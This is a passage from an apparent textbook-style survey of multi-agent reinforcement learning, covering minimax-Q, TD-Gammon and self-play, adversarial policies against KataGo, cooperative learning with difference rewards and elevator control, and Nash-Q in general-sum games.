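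After two tests, the Q-learner that won 76.3 per cent of its games against the hand-written policy looked like the best choice. But good results against a range of opponents don't limit how badly a policy can do against the next one. Game theorists measure this weakness as *exploitability*, which is how much more the best reply to a policy wins than it would against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing each action with probability one third has an exploitability of 0. Testing a policy against a trained challenger gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, because a better challenger might win by more. Littman's challengers were Q-learners with limited training, so even the minimax-Q policies may be more exploitable than their scores suggest.

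### Whether to stop learning

Littman tested a fixed policy against an opponent that had trained against it. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a 1997 report, Uther and Veloso (2003) let both players keep learning through 100,000 games of hexagonal soccer. Q-learning took an early lead, and minimax-Q never quite caught up. Uther and Veloso explained that a Q-learner's preferred action keeps changing as it updates, so over time its moves come to resemble the best random mixture of actions. A third algorithm counted how often the opponent took each action in each state and chose the best reply to those frequencies. It learned faster than minimax-Q and eventually played better.

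Littman had foreseen the objection in 1994. He agreed that continual adaptation could partly replace a safe fixed policy, but warned that an opponent could lead such an agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it. In his retrospective, he calls separating training from testing awkward, but still thinks it reasonable to want learning to end in a good fixed policy, as it does in supervised learning. Uther and Veloso concede that their own learners, if they stopped updating, would fail against a learning opponent. The right test depends on whether the agent will still be learning when it meets its opponents.

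A second criticism, which is harder to answer, is that minimax-Q converges only if the players repeatedly try every pair of actions in every state, and the agent chooses only one action in each pair. If the opponent never makes a certain move, the table entries for that move are never updated. Uther and Veloso started their entries at 0. When their agent scored a goal by luck, the position before the goal still had a value of 0, because the agent had to assume that some reply it had not yet seen would have prevented the goal. They found the algorithm almost useless until they filled untried entries with the lowest value already found for the same action.

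Littman had started his entries at 1, the value of a goal. This avoids that trouble but causes the opposite one, because the agent treats replies the opponent has never tried as harmless and does not prepare for them. In the retrospective, he accepts the general point that an unhelpful opponent may expose minimax-Q to only a small part of the game, and that the policy may then play extremely badly in the test. Opponents in a zero-sum game have no reason to be helpful.

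*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) introduced the R-Max algorithm, which he regards as a major improvement. An R-Max agent builds a model of the game from its experience and always follows the best policy for that model. Wherever it has too little experience, it assumes the highest possible reward. Either the assumption is correct and the agent does well, or the agent learns what really happens there and corrects the model. Sutton's exploration bonus was similar, but R-Max comes with a proof, for zero-sum games as well as for single agents, that all but a limited number of the agent's steps are close to optimal. The limit is polynomial, so it does not grow exponentially with the size of the game. Mistakes are counted over the agent's whole life, so R-Max needs no separate test. Minimax-Q had no guarantee in 1994, and Littman could not prove that it converged until Csaba Szepesvári helped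 him state the conditions.

### TD-Gammon

Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many to list in a table, so Gerald Tesauro's program used a neural network instead. It trained by playing against copies of itself, a method called *self-play*.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that takes in a board position and estimates the chances of each result. The network plays both sides, scoring every legal move and making the one that scores best for the side to play. It learns from these games by temporal differences, and the only reward is the final result. Because the network starts with random weights, it plays at random at first, and early games could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 in human games.

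Tesauro was surprised that the network learned anything. In the first experiments it received only the number of checkers at each location, with no advice about good play. It learned basic tactics, such as hitting exposed checkers, within a few thousand games and subtler ideas after tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from records of expert games and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

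TD-Gammon itself also used Neurogammon's hand-designed features, so it was no longer free of human knowledge. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.0, with more training and a short search, lost 7 points over 38 games at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon. Version 2.1 played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and lost by one point after leading until the last game.

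Samples of 40 or 50 games are small for a game with dice, so the better evidence is that experts changed how they played. For thirty years, nearly all experts had played a bold move called slotting on certain opening rolls. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher. Some top players tried that move and had notable success in tournaments, where slotting then virtually disappeared.

### The help of the dice

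Tesauro thought that the dice explained part of this success. They carry the players into positions that neither would have chosen, so the learner sees much more of the game. They also help even random games to end, which matters because the network learns nothing about winning until a game is won. Finally, they make the value of a position smoother, so a small change on the board usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas in chess it can turn a win into a loss.

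A program that trains by self-play in a game without dice may visit only a narrow range of positions. Tesauro warned that it could then develop a "horrible strategy" that gives consistent results against itself. Researchers had already encountered such problems in checkers and Go.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, went further and argued that TD-Gammon's success owed more to the game of backgammon than to temporal-difference learning. They used a similar network but no reinforcement learning. In each round, their program played the current champion against a slightly altered copy of itself for a few games. If this challenger won clearly, the program moved the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro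 had trained on expert preferences.

Pollack and Blair believed this was close to the level of Tesauro's first networks, though Tesauro partly disagreed, and they did not claim to rival the later versions of TD-Gammon. When they repeated the run ten times with the same settings, only one run produced a competitive player. They had to make the rule for challenges stricter before all ten did. The experiment still shows that self-play at backgammon can work with a very crude learner.

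Their reason was that backgammon stays undecided for a long time. As long as the two sides' checkers can still hit each other, each player's chance of winning usually stays between about 15 and 85 per cent, so the program can learn from nearly every move. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength, because playing a copy of itself keeps the program's chance of winning near a half. When Pollack and Blair had the program practise against a fixed opponent instead, it learned slowly from a strong one, which it seldom beat, and soon stopped learning much from a weak one.

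### Why self-play can settle on weak play

A program that learns by playing against itself can stop improving while it still plays poorly. Pollack and Blair described self-play as a game between a teacher, who looks for the student's weaknesses, and a student, who tries to avoid correction. When one program plays both roles, it can meet both goals by steering towards familiar positions, playing for draws or letting the two sides take turns winning. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium of the training process, although the program may still play the game badly. Pollack and Blair called such outcomes *mediocre stable states*, and thought that the dice and the lack of draws protected backgammon from them.

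The mathematical case for self-play applies to an idealised form called *fictitious play*, in which each player chooses the best reply to the other's average behaviour over all past rounds. In rock, paper, scissors, a player whose opponent has favoured rock will play paper more often, and over time both players' averages approach a third for each action. A player that replies only to the opponent's latest policy can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without improving. Practical self-play is usually closer to replying to the latest policy, and it adds a neural network that must estimate the value of positions it was not trained on.

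Some researchers expected the cycles to matter less at a high level of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) cites an argument that games like Go become more *transitive* as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C. A generally weak opponent should then be unable to beat a program well above human level.

### Superhuman Go programs

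Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains by self-play and searches ahead before each move. They stated the problem as a zero-sum Markov game, citing Shapley. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it, a method close to Littman's last test. The adversary started from random weights and played early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones. It could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond to a position, but it could not read the network's weights. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

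The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though its training used less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary. It wins by drawing KataGo into leaving a large ring of its own stones open to capture, a danger that human players easily learn to see. Human experts have used the same strategy, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

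Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate KataGo's exploitability. The adversary's results give a very high lower bound on it, just as the challengers' results gave a lower bound for Littman's policies. KataGo's record against professionals did not reveal this weakness. The attack requires many practice games against a fixed copy of the program, which is a strong assumption, but anyone can download such a copy of KataGo.

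KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

By May 2024, KataGo had trained on such positions for more than a year. A new adversary still won 56 per cent of games against that month's version with a variant of the same trick, even when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move. Another adversary had found an unrelated trick that worked on an earlier version when KataGo searched fewer positions.

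Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds did better against deeper search, winning 42 per cent of games at about 65,000 positions per move. The repeated training gave the program some protection, but it still defended far less well than a careful amateur does.

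For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness. It lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained version of the original adversary. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program whose only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way may never discover what it misjudges. This is still a conjecture, and they allow that the fault may lie in deep learning more generally. A direct test would require a comparably strong Go program trained in another way, for example against a varied population of opponents.

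Defending against any one known attack took little computing, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method called MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for situations that a policy handles badly. It might make a wider range of practice feasible, although a bad situation matters in a game only if some opponent can bring it about.

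Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the program keep learning while an adversary studies it. Uther and Veloso had argued for much the same thing in 1997. Littman's warning would apply to this approach, since an adversary that can influence what a program learns may be able to teach it worse behavior.

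## Learning as part of a team

Agents learning as a team still face non-stationarity, because each agent's results depend on what its teammates do, and they are learning too. This is true even though teammates, unlike opponents, have no reason to deceive or exploit one another. A team can also settle on a way of working together that is much worse than another available to it. When the reward goes to the team as a whole, no agent can tell how much of it came from its own actions.

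### Hunters that share what they know

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether Q-learners that communicate do better than the same number that do not. Hunters and prey move up, down, left or right on a grid, and the prey moves at random. In the basic task, a hunter catches a prey by sharing its square. Hunters receive a reward for a catch and a small penalty for each move without one.

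A hunter sees only a limited distance. Its state is the position of the nearest prey relative to itself, or "nothing in sight". If it could see three squares in each direction, there would be 7 × 7 = 49 possible positions for the prey, and its table would need 50 states.

Tan tried three kinds of sharing: current sensations, past episodes and learned policies. To test sharing sensations, he gave a single hunter a scout that moved at random, could not catch anything, and reported what it saw. The hunter used its own view when a prey was in sight and the scout's report otherwise. Hunters with a scout generally caught the prey in fewer steps, and the benefit grew with the distance the scout could see.

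He then had two hunters scout for each other, and compared them with two hunters that did not communicate.

| How far the hunters could see | Effect of sharing during training | Effect of sharing after training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | Slower catches | No clear difference |
| Middle distance | No clear difference | Faster catches |
| Longest distance | Faster catches | Faster catches |

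Short-sighted scouts made learning worse because they could not keep a prey in view. One hunter would report a prey but lose sight of it before its partner had learned to catch up with it. The partner had more situations to learn about and too little reliable information about any of them.

Sharing policies or episodes gave more consistent results. When two hunters used and updated a single table, it received twice as many corrections per step, and they learned much faster than two separate learners. Hunters that kept their own tables but averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps also learned faster. In another version, a hunter that caught a prey sent its partner the whole sequence of sensations, actions and rewards that led to the catch, and the partner replayed it as if it were its own. Episodes from an expert hunter, which always took the shortest path to the prey, helped most.

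Each hunter could catch prey alone, and hunters that never exchanged policies or episodes eventually performed as well as those that did. Hunters that communicated reached that level sooner, but they had to send messages to do so.

### When one hunter is not enough

The results changed when a catch required two hunters, each on the prey's square or next to it. With two hunters and two prey, independent learners tended to run straight for the nearest prey. If they happened to choose the same one, they caught it and received the reward; otherwise, both received the penalty for every step. Each hunter's table held only the position of the prey, so a hunter could not take its partner's position into account. More training did not help, and their performance kept fluctuating.

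Tan then added the partner's position to each hunter's state. These hunters started more slowly than the independent ones but soon overtook them, and eventually needed far fewer steps. Hunters that also reported sightings to each other started more slowly still and finished best. The order was the same with only one prey, even though two independent hunters could not then choose different targets. Tan took this as a sign that hunters aware of each other had learned to herd the prey, but he could not analyse their movements closely enough to confirm it.

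The slow start comes from the size of the table. A hunter with 50 states for the prey needs 50 × 50 = 2,500 states if it also tracks one partner in the same way, and 125,000 if it tracks two. In a survey of cooperative multiagent learning, Panait and Luke warn that complexity can rise rapidly with the number of agents or the sophistication of their behaviour. Tan limited the growth by having each hunter consider only the nearest prey, and asked whether agents could learn what to ignore.

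### Independent and joint-action learners

Tan's independent hunters failed partly because they could not see their partners. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) asked how much an agent gains if it can see everything its partner does. Instead of a grid, they used common-interest games that the same agents play repeatedly, with no states and no future rewards to discount.

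They compared two kinds of learner. An *independent learner* ignores the other agent and keeps one value for each of its own actions, which it updates by

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

A *joint-action learner* keeps a value Q(a, b) for every pair of actions, its own action a and the partner's action b. To choose, it also needs to predict what the partner will do, and as in fictitious play it treats the frequencies of the partner's past actions as probabilities:

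value of a = Σ P(b) Q(a, b)

where the sum runs over the partner's actions.

Both kinds of learner explored by choosing actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(value/T), so they chose actions with higher estimated values more often. The temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. If two actions have values of 7 and 3, the agent picks the higher-valued one 56 per cent of the time when T is 16 and 88 per cent when T is 2. The temperature fell during training, so the agents explored less over time.

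In the first game, both agents receive 10 if they choose matching actions and 0 if they do not. If an agent's partner chose between the actions with equal probability, both would be worth 5 on average. But once chance leads one agent to choose an action slightly more often, the other earns more by matching it, which strengthens the first agent's preference for that action. Pairs of independent learners nearly always coordinated within about 50 rounds, and settled on each of the two solutions in about half of the trials.

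Joint-action learners did only slightly better, although they had much more information. Suppose the partner has chosen "left" in seven rounds out of ten. A joint-action learner has separate values for a match (10) and a mismatch (0), so it values "left" at 0.7 × 10 = 7. An independent learner that has tried "left" often enough has received 10 about seven times in ten, so it also values "left" at about 7. Both learners use the same rule to choose actions from these values, so the joint-action learner's extra information has almost no effect on its behaviour.

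### The penalty game

A second game made it risky to aim for the best result.

| | B: first action | B: middle action | B: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: first action** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **A: middle action** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A: third action** | k | 0 | 10 |

Each cell shows the payoff that both agents receive, and k is a penalty no greater than zero. The game has three equilibria in which neither agent randomises. Two of them give each agent 10, and the one in the middle cell gives each agent 2.

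At the start of training, the agents choose more or less at random. If k = −100, agent A's first and third actions then each average (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30, while its middle action averages 2/3. A therefore begins to favour the middle action, and B does the same for the same reason. Once B mostly plays the middle action, that action is A's best reply. Both kinds of learner are almost certain to end up with a reward of 2 when they could have had 10.

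Even a fairly predictable teammate can make the best action look like a mistake if it occasionally explores. Suppose B plays its first action nine times in ten and its third action once. A's first action then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, while the middle action gives 0.

Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of a range of values for the penalty k, and found that the agents reached one of the best equilibria more often as k approached zero. By a rough estimate, the change begins near k = −8, because against a partner that chooses at random, the first action looks better than the middle one only if k is above that value.

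### The climbing game

In the penalty game the agents go straight to a poor equilibrium. In the climbing game they reach one by a longer route.

| | B: first action | B: second action | B: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: first action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A: second action** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A: third action** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

1. With random partners, A's three actions average about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, and B's average about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents come to prefer their third action, which pays 5.
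2. While A keeps to its third action, B tries its second action and finds that it pays 6. B switches.
3. A now faces B's second action. Its own third action pays 6, but its second action pays 7, so A switches too.
4. The agents stay there. If either tried its first action alone, both would lose 30.

To get the payoff of 11, both agents must switch actions in the same round. Suppose each agent usually plays its second action and tries each of the other two once in every 40 rounds. When A tries its first action, B is playing its second 38 times in 40, and A loses 30. A's estimate for its first action, which could lead to 11, therefore settles near −28.

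The game also shows how non-stationarity differs between teams and opponents. Teammates that switch to better replies cannot cycle, as players of rock, paper, scissors can, because each switch raises the shared payoff, here from 5 to 6 to 7. The table is finite, so the switching eventually stops at a cell whose payoff is the highest in both its row and its column, though perhaps not in the whole table.

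Claus and Boutilier stated this as a theorem. For both kinds of learner, the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches one if their learning rates fall as Q-learning requires, they never rule out any action entirely, and their exploration dies away. The supporting argument is partly informal. It says that the agents need to explore often enough to find the next improvement, but seldom enough that they rarely explore at the same time and mislead each other.

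Claus and Boutilier admit that the guarantee may have little practical value in complicated games. Exploration falls with time, so each step of the climb takes longer than the last. Joint-action learners are also slowed by their long memories. After hundreds of rounds in which B played its third action, A needs many contrary observations before it believes that B has changed. In early experiments, Claus and Boutilier had some success with agents that based their predictions only on recent rounds.

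### Optimistic exploration

Two joint-action learners stuck at a reward of 2 in the penalty game have, in a sense, already learned the solution, because each agent's table shows that matching first actions yield 10. However, under the usual rule, both agents weight that 10 by the chance that their partner will cooperate.

Claus and Boutilier therefore changed how the agents score actions when they explore. They proposed three rules:

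- *Optimistic* exploration scores an action by the best payoff it could bring if the partner made the ideal reply.
- *Weighted optimistic* exploration multiplies that best payoff by the estimated probability of the ideal reply.
- The *combined* rule adds a share of the best payoff to a share of the ordinary expected value. The experiment gave each a weight of one half.

They tested these rules on the penalty game with a penalty of 10. The scores against a partner that chooses at random are as follows.

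| Rule | First or third action | Middle action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | 0 | 0.67 |
| Optimistic | 10 | 2 |
| Weighted optimistic | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Combined | 5 | 1.33 |

Agents using the ordinary rule sometimes reached a payoff of 10 and sometimes settled for 2. Purely optimistic agents did badly because they always scored the first and third actions equally, whatever their partner had been doing, so they had no way to agree on one and kept incurring the penalty. Agents using the weighted or combined rule reached 10 every time, and those using the combined rule lost less while learning.

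This result depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100, the first action's combined score against a random partner would be −10 (half of 10 plus half of −30), and the agents would again prefer the middle action at first. With equal weights, the combined rule initially favours the better actions only if the penalty is below 32. The weighted rule has no such limit because it disregards the penalty, but agents that use it may incur heavy penalties while they learn. Claus and Boutilier describe their experiments as preliminary and suggest tuning the weights to the problem.

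They thought little could be done for independent learners, which do not know that the reward for an action depends on what other agents do. An independent learner could favour actions whose rewards vary widely, since the variation might come from another agent, but they felt this went against the spirit of ignoring the other agents. Later researchers tried a simpler form of optimism, in which the agent raises its estimate of an action's value quickly after a good result and lowers it slowly after a bad one. This method treats bad results as the effect of a teammate's exploration. In games where the rewards themselves are random, the agent therefore overestimates actions that were only lucky.

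Agents can avoid much of this search by communicating, as in the Contract Net, or by following a convention from their designer, such as "always use the first action". Learning is most useful when agents have neither option, but the traps are also hardest to escape in that case.

### Credit within a team

The penalty and climbing games have two players. In a larger team, credit assignment among the agents becomes a further obstacle.

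David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, of NASA's Ames Research Center, surveyed how to design large groups of agents that have little or no central control but must do well on a score for the whole system in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). The simplest design rewards every agent with the team's score. This rewards the right thing, but Wolpert and Tumer argue in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* that it works very poorly in large systems, where an agent can hardly detect the effect of its own action among the effects of everyone else's. They compare it to paying employees in stock options, because an employee can see how good work affects the share price much more easily in a small firm than in a large one.

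Rewarding each agent for its own local results gives it a clearer learning signal but may encourage behavior that hurts the team. For example, a router that sends every data packet along the route that looks quickest may create a bottleneck that slows the whole network.

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to pay each agent the difference it makes. If G is the team's score, z is what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is what everyone except agent i did, then agent i's *difference reward* is

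Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, c)

where c is a fixed action that replaces agent i's real one. In the simplest version, c means doing nothing, and the reward is the team's score minus its score without that agent. Wolpert and Tumer named it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

Suppose three robots have to cover three sites, and the team scores one point for each site with at least one robot. Robot A is at site 1, and robots B and C are both at site 2, so the team scores 2.

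| Robot | Team's score | Score without this robot | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, alone at site 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, sharing site 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C, sharing site 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Now B correctly moves to the empty site 3. At the same moment A, which is exploring, leaves site 1 and joins C at site 2. The team still covers two sites, so a shared reward would stay at 2 and B would learn nothing from its move. Under difference rewards, B's reward rises from 0 to 1 and A's falls from 1 to 0.

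With the difference reward, an agent also cannot increase its own reward by lowering the team's score. The term after the minus sign does not depend on agent i's action, so changing that action alters Dᵢ and G by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a system with this kind of alignment *factored*. They point out that any reward has this property if it equals the team's score minus something the agent cannot affect, so the designer can subtract whichever such term removes the most noise.

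There is often a better comparison than doing nothing. Wolpert and Tumer show that, under fairly mild assumptions, an agent gets the clearest signal when its reward is the team's score minus the average score over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. They call this reward the "aristocrat utility". In the example, before anyone moved, the team would have scored 2 points if B chose site 1 or 2, and 3 points if B chose site 3. If B were equally likely to choose each site, the average would be 2.33, so B would receive −0.33 for staying at site 2 and 0.67 for moving to site 3.

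Once B starts to learn from this reward, its probabilities change and the average no longer fits its behaviour. Wolpert and Tumer usually avoid this by choosing a fixed c close to the agent's average action. In their notation, an agent with three possible moves would count as making a third of each move.

They tested the idea on a puzzle in which people choose which night of the week to visit a bar that is dull when nearly empty and unpleasant when crowded. They reported that difference rewards had earlier outperformed a shared reward by orders of magnitude on this problem. In simulated networks, routers that used difference rewards carried more traffic than routers that always chose the shortest path. In slides on the method, José Vidal recommended difference rewards but said it remained to be seen how well they would work in more complex domains.

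One practical obstacle is computing what the team's score would have been in a situation that did not happen. This is easy with three robots and a formula, but difficult when the score comes from a real factory or from a reward function that the designer cannot write down.

Difference rewards do not solve the coordination problem either. If B and C both notice that they earn nothing at site 2 and move to site 3, they leave site 2 empty and still earn nothing. Difference rewards also would not help the agents in the penalty game. For each action of the partner, the method subtracts the same amount from the rewards for all three of the agent's actions, so the gap between −30 and 0.67 stays the same.

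### Four elevators and one shared cost

A shared reward can still be enough for a small team, even on a large problem. The best evidence from this period comes from *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, in which Robert Crites and Andrew Barto simulated four elevators in a ten-storey building during an afternoon rush hour. On average, about 750 people want to go down to the lobby, and a few travel between other floors. The number of people arriving at each upper floor every five minutes varies from 1 to 18.

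Each elevator had its own Q-learning agent. As its car approached a floor, the agent chose whether to stop or continue. Fixed rules limited some choices. For example, a car could not pass a floor where a passenger wanted to get out, or stop to pick people up where another car had already stopped. A rough count of the possible buttons, positions and directions gives about 10²² states, too many for a table, so the agents used neural networks.

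All four agents received the same cost, based on the squared waiting times of everyone still waiting. In *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Crites and Barto (1998) squared the times to penalise a controller that makes a few people wait very long. Waits of 2 and 8 seconds have the same average as waits of 4 and 6 seconds, but the average of their squares is 34 instead of 26. Decisions come at irregular intervals, so the discount depends on the time between them. A cost one minute away counts for about 55 per cent of an immediate one.

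In a real building, the controller can detect when somebody presses a button but not how many people join the queue afterwards. Crites and Barto tried one penalty based on the true waiting times, which are available in the simulator, and another based on estimates of the later arrivals from the button presses. The estimated penalty worked somewhat better according to the first article and almost as well according to the second. Either way, an elevator could have learned from information available in a real building.

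Ten of the 47 numbers that each agent received described where the other cars were and which floors they were approaching, so the agents resembled Tan's hunters that could see their partners. The agents did not know what the others were about to do. In one version, all four agents shared a single network, so each learned from the others' experience and all followed the same policy. In the other, each had its own network and could specialise.

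Each version trained for 60,000 hours of simulated time, which took four days on a workstation. Crites and Barto then compared both with existing control methods over 30 simulated hours. Training had included only downward traffic, but some tests added passengers going up from the lobby. The table gives the average wait in seconds, followed by the share of passengers who waited more than a minute.

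| Controller | Down traffic only | Plus 2 passengers a minute going up | Plus 4 passengers a minute going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECTOR, similar to many real systems | 21.4 (1.12%) | 27.3 (9.24%) | 30.3 (13.50%) |
| FIM, which searches for the best assignment of cars | 16.0 (0.11%) | 17.9 (0.50%) | 20.8 (3.10%) |
| ESA, which searches for the fastest way to serve everyone | 15.1 (0.25%) | 18.0 (1.56%) | 20.1 (3.12%) |
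| Learned, one shared network | 14.8 (0.09%) | 16.9 (1.53%) | 18.6 (2.49%) |
| Learned, four separate networks | 14.7 (0.07%) | 16.9 (1.40%) | 18.8 (2.40%) |

With downward traffic only, the learned controllers cut the average wait by almost a third compared with SECTOR. They beat ESA by only 0.3 or 0.4 seconds, but ESA uses the true queue lengths, which a real elevator does not have. Both search methods also required so much computing that they would have been hard to run in real time. The learned controllers had the shortest total journey times too, although they were not trained to shorten the ride itself. FIM did better on one measure, the share of passengers who waited more than a minute. With a little upward traffic, its figure was only 0.5 per cent, about a third of the learned controllers' figure.

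All of this happened in a fairly realistic simulator, though its elevator cars could reach full speed within half a floor. Comparisons with commercial systems are also uncertain, because manufacturers kept their algorithms secret and described them mainly in marketing material. Crites and Barto could claim only that they had beaten the best methods they knew of.

Crites and Barto were surprised that separate networks did as well as a shared one. Each separate network learned from only one elevator car's experience, while the other three cars were changing their policies. With only four agents, each has a noticeable effect on the shared reward, so the result does not contradict Wolpert and Tumer's warning about large teams. Crites and Barto did not try difference rewards, so it is unclear whether these would have shortened the waits further.

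### Cooperative learning in the mid-2020s

The elevator study also anticipated what became a common way to train teams. Crites and Barto noted that when the cost uses the true waiting times, only the critic needs them, so the finished controller can run without them. Many later methods train agents in a simulator with a critic that receives every agent's observations and actions, then have each agent act on its own observations. Researchers call this *centralised training with decentralised execution*. It helps with non-stationarity during training because a critic that takes the teammates' actions into account can distinguish a change in their behaviour from a change in the environment.

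Difference rewards are still used, often inside that critic. A neural network can learn to estimate how well the team would have done if one agent had acted differently, so designers don't need a formula. But the estimate may be poor, and designers who know the reward function can sometimes do better by computing the difference directly from it. Many popular methods for training teams still don't explicitly divide the credit among agents.

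In 2025, researchers were also still working on Tan's problem with short-sighted scouts. Each agent in a team must see far enough to get the information it needs, but not so far that irrelevant detail overwhelms it. One recent approach learns how far agents should see by trying different distances during training and favouring those that work best. Its developers report gains in three common test environments.

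Independent learning has done better than the penalty game would suggest. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a widely used set of small video-game battles in which each unit on a side acts on its own limited view. In these battles, independent learners have matched or beaten several methods designed for teams when trained with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in one update. This limit may help because teammates that change slowly are easier to learn alongside.

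However, many of the original battles were so predictable that agents could win some of them by choosing actions based only on how much time had passed. Such agents hardly needed to respond to one another. A later version of the challenge added random starting positions and units to prevent this.

The early experiments help explain when independent learners are enough. Tan's hunters did not need to share policies or episodes when each could catch a prey alone, and the elevators did not need to know one another's next moves because each could see where the others were. In both tasks, an agent could usually improve the team's result by changing its own behaviour while the others kept theirs the same. In the penalty and climbing games, the best result requires two agents to change together, and even joint-action learners failed unless something pushed them to try the joint change.

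## Learning among agents whose interests partly conflict

Separately owned agents often have interests that partly align and partly conflict. For example, two delivery robots from rival firms that meet at a narrow doorway both want to avoid a jam, but each would rather go first. Michael Littman left such general-sum games out of his 1994 paper on minimax-Q, expecting to have something to say about them by the next deadline. In his retrospective, he writes that they turned out to be extremely subtle, and he doubts that anyone can meaningfully solve the general case.

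### Three equilibria at one doorway

The doorway problem is a version of the game of chicken. The payoffs below come from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003). Robot A's payoff is listed first.

| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A dares** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each robot does best to do the opposite of what the other does, so there are two equilibria in which one dares and the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each robot dares half the time and earns 1.5 on average. If both yielded, each would earn 2, but this is not an equilibrium because either robot could get 3 by daring instead.

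The penalty game also had several equilibria, but its teammates agreed about which were best. Here A prefers the equilibrium in which A dares, and B prefers the one in which B dares. If each robot acts on its preference, both dare and both get nothing. The table gives two separate learners no basis for choosing an equilibrium.

### Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, made the first influential attempt to carry Q-learning over to these games. Minimax-Q values a new state by the agent's best worst case, which makes little sense when the other agent is not trying to do harm. Hu and Wellman's algorithm, later called *Nash-Q*, instead treats the values stored for that state as a small game, finds a Nash equilibrium of it, and uses the agent's payoff there:

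Vᵢ(s′) = agent i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the game Q₁(s′), …, Qₙ(s′)

Each agent therefore has to estimate the other agents' values as well as its own, which requires it to observe their rewards. It also has to pick an equilibrium. If the new state is the doorway, its value to A is 3, 1 or 1.5, depending on the equilibrium, and two agents that pick different equilibria will update earlier states with incompatible values. Hu and Wellman recommended the algorithm for games with a unique equilibrium and said other games would require additional techniques.

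In 1998, Hu and Wellman published a proof that their multiagent Q-learning algorithm converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions. The proof relied on a lemma stating that each round of updating is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Ordinary Q-learning has this property because the largest of several numbers cannot change by more than the largest change in any one of them. Bowling's *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000) identified a flaw in the lemma's proof and gave a counterexample.

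An invented example suggests why equilibrium values are harder to control. Suppose agent A earns 10 if agent B goes left and 0 if B goes right, whatever A does. B earns 0.1 for going left and 0 for going right, so B goes left and the state is worth 10 to A. If the estimate for going left in B's table falls by 0.2, from 0.1 to −0.1, B goes right and the state's value in A's table falls by 10, to 0.

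Bowling restored the lemma by strengthening its assumptions, which narrowed the class of games it covers. According to the 2003 survey, convergence is assured only if the stored values form one of two kinds of game at every step of learning, including the early steps when the values are mostly wrong. One kind has an outcome that is best for everybody, as in a team game. The other has a *saddle point*, an equilibrium in which no agent is harmed if another departs from it, as in a zero-sum game. The survey calls this condition extremely unlikely to hold, and adds that natural examples are hard to find outside team games and zero-sum games, which earlier algorithms already handled.

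Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested Nash-Q on two grid games for two players, both of which broke the conditions that guarantee convergence during learning. The algorithm still always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium values, but it sometimes failed in the game with three. Agents using Nash-Q were also more likely than ordinary Q-learners to find a pair of paths that was best for both, and both players did better if at least one of them used it. These results are useful evidence for small games, but they also show that the difficulty lies in choosing among equilibria, which the algorithm left open.

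### Friends, foes and a traffic light

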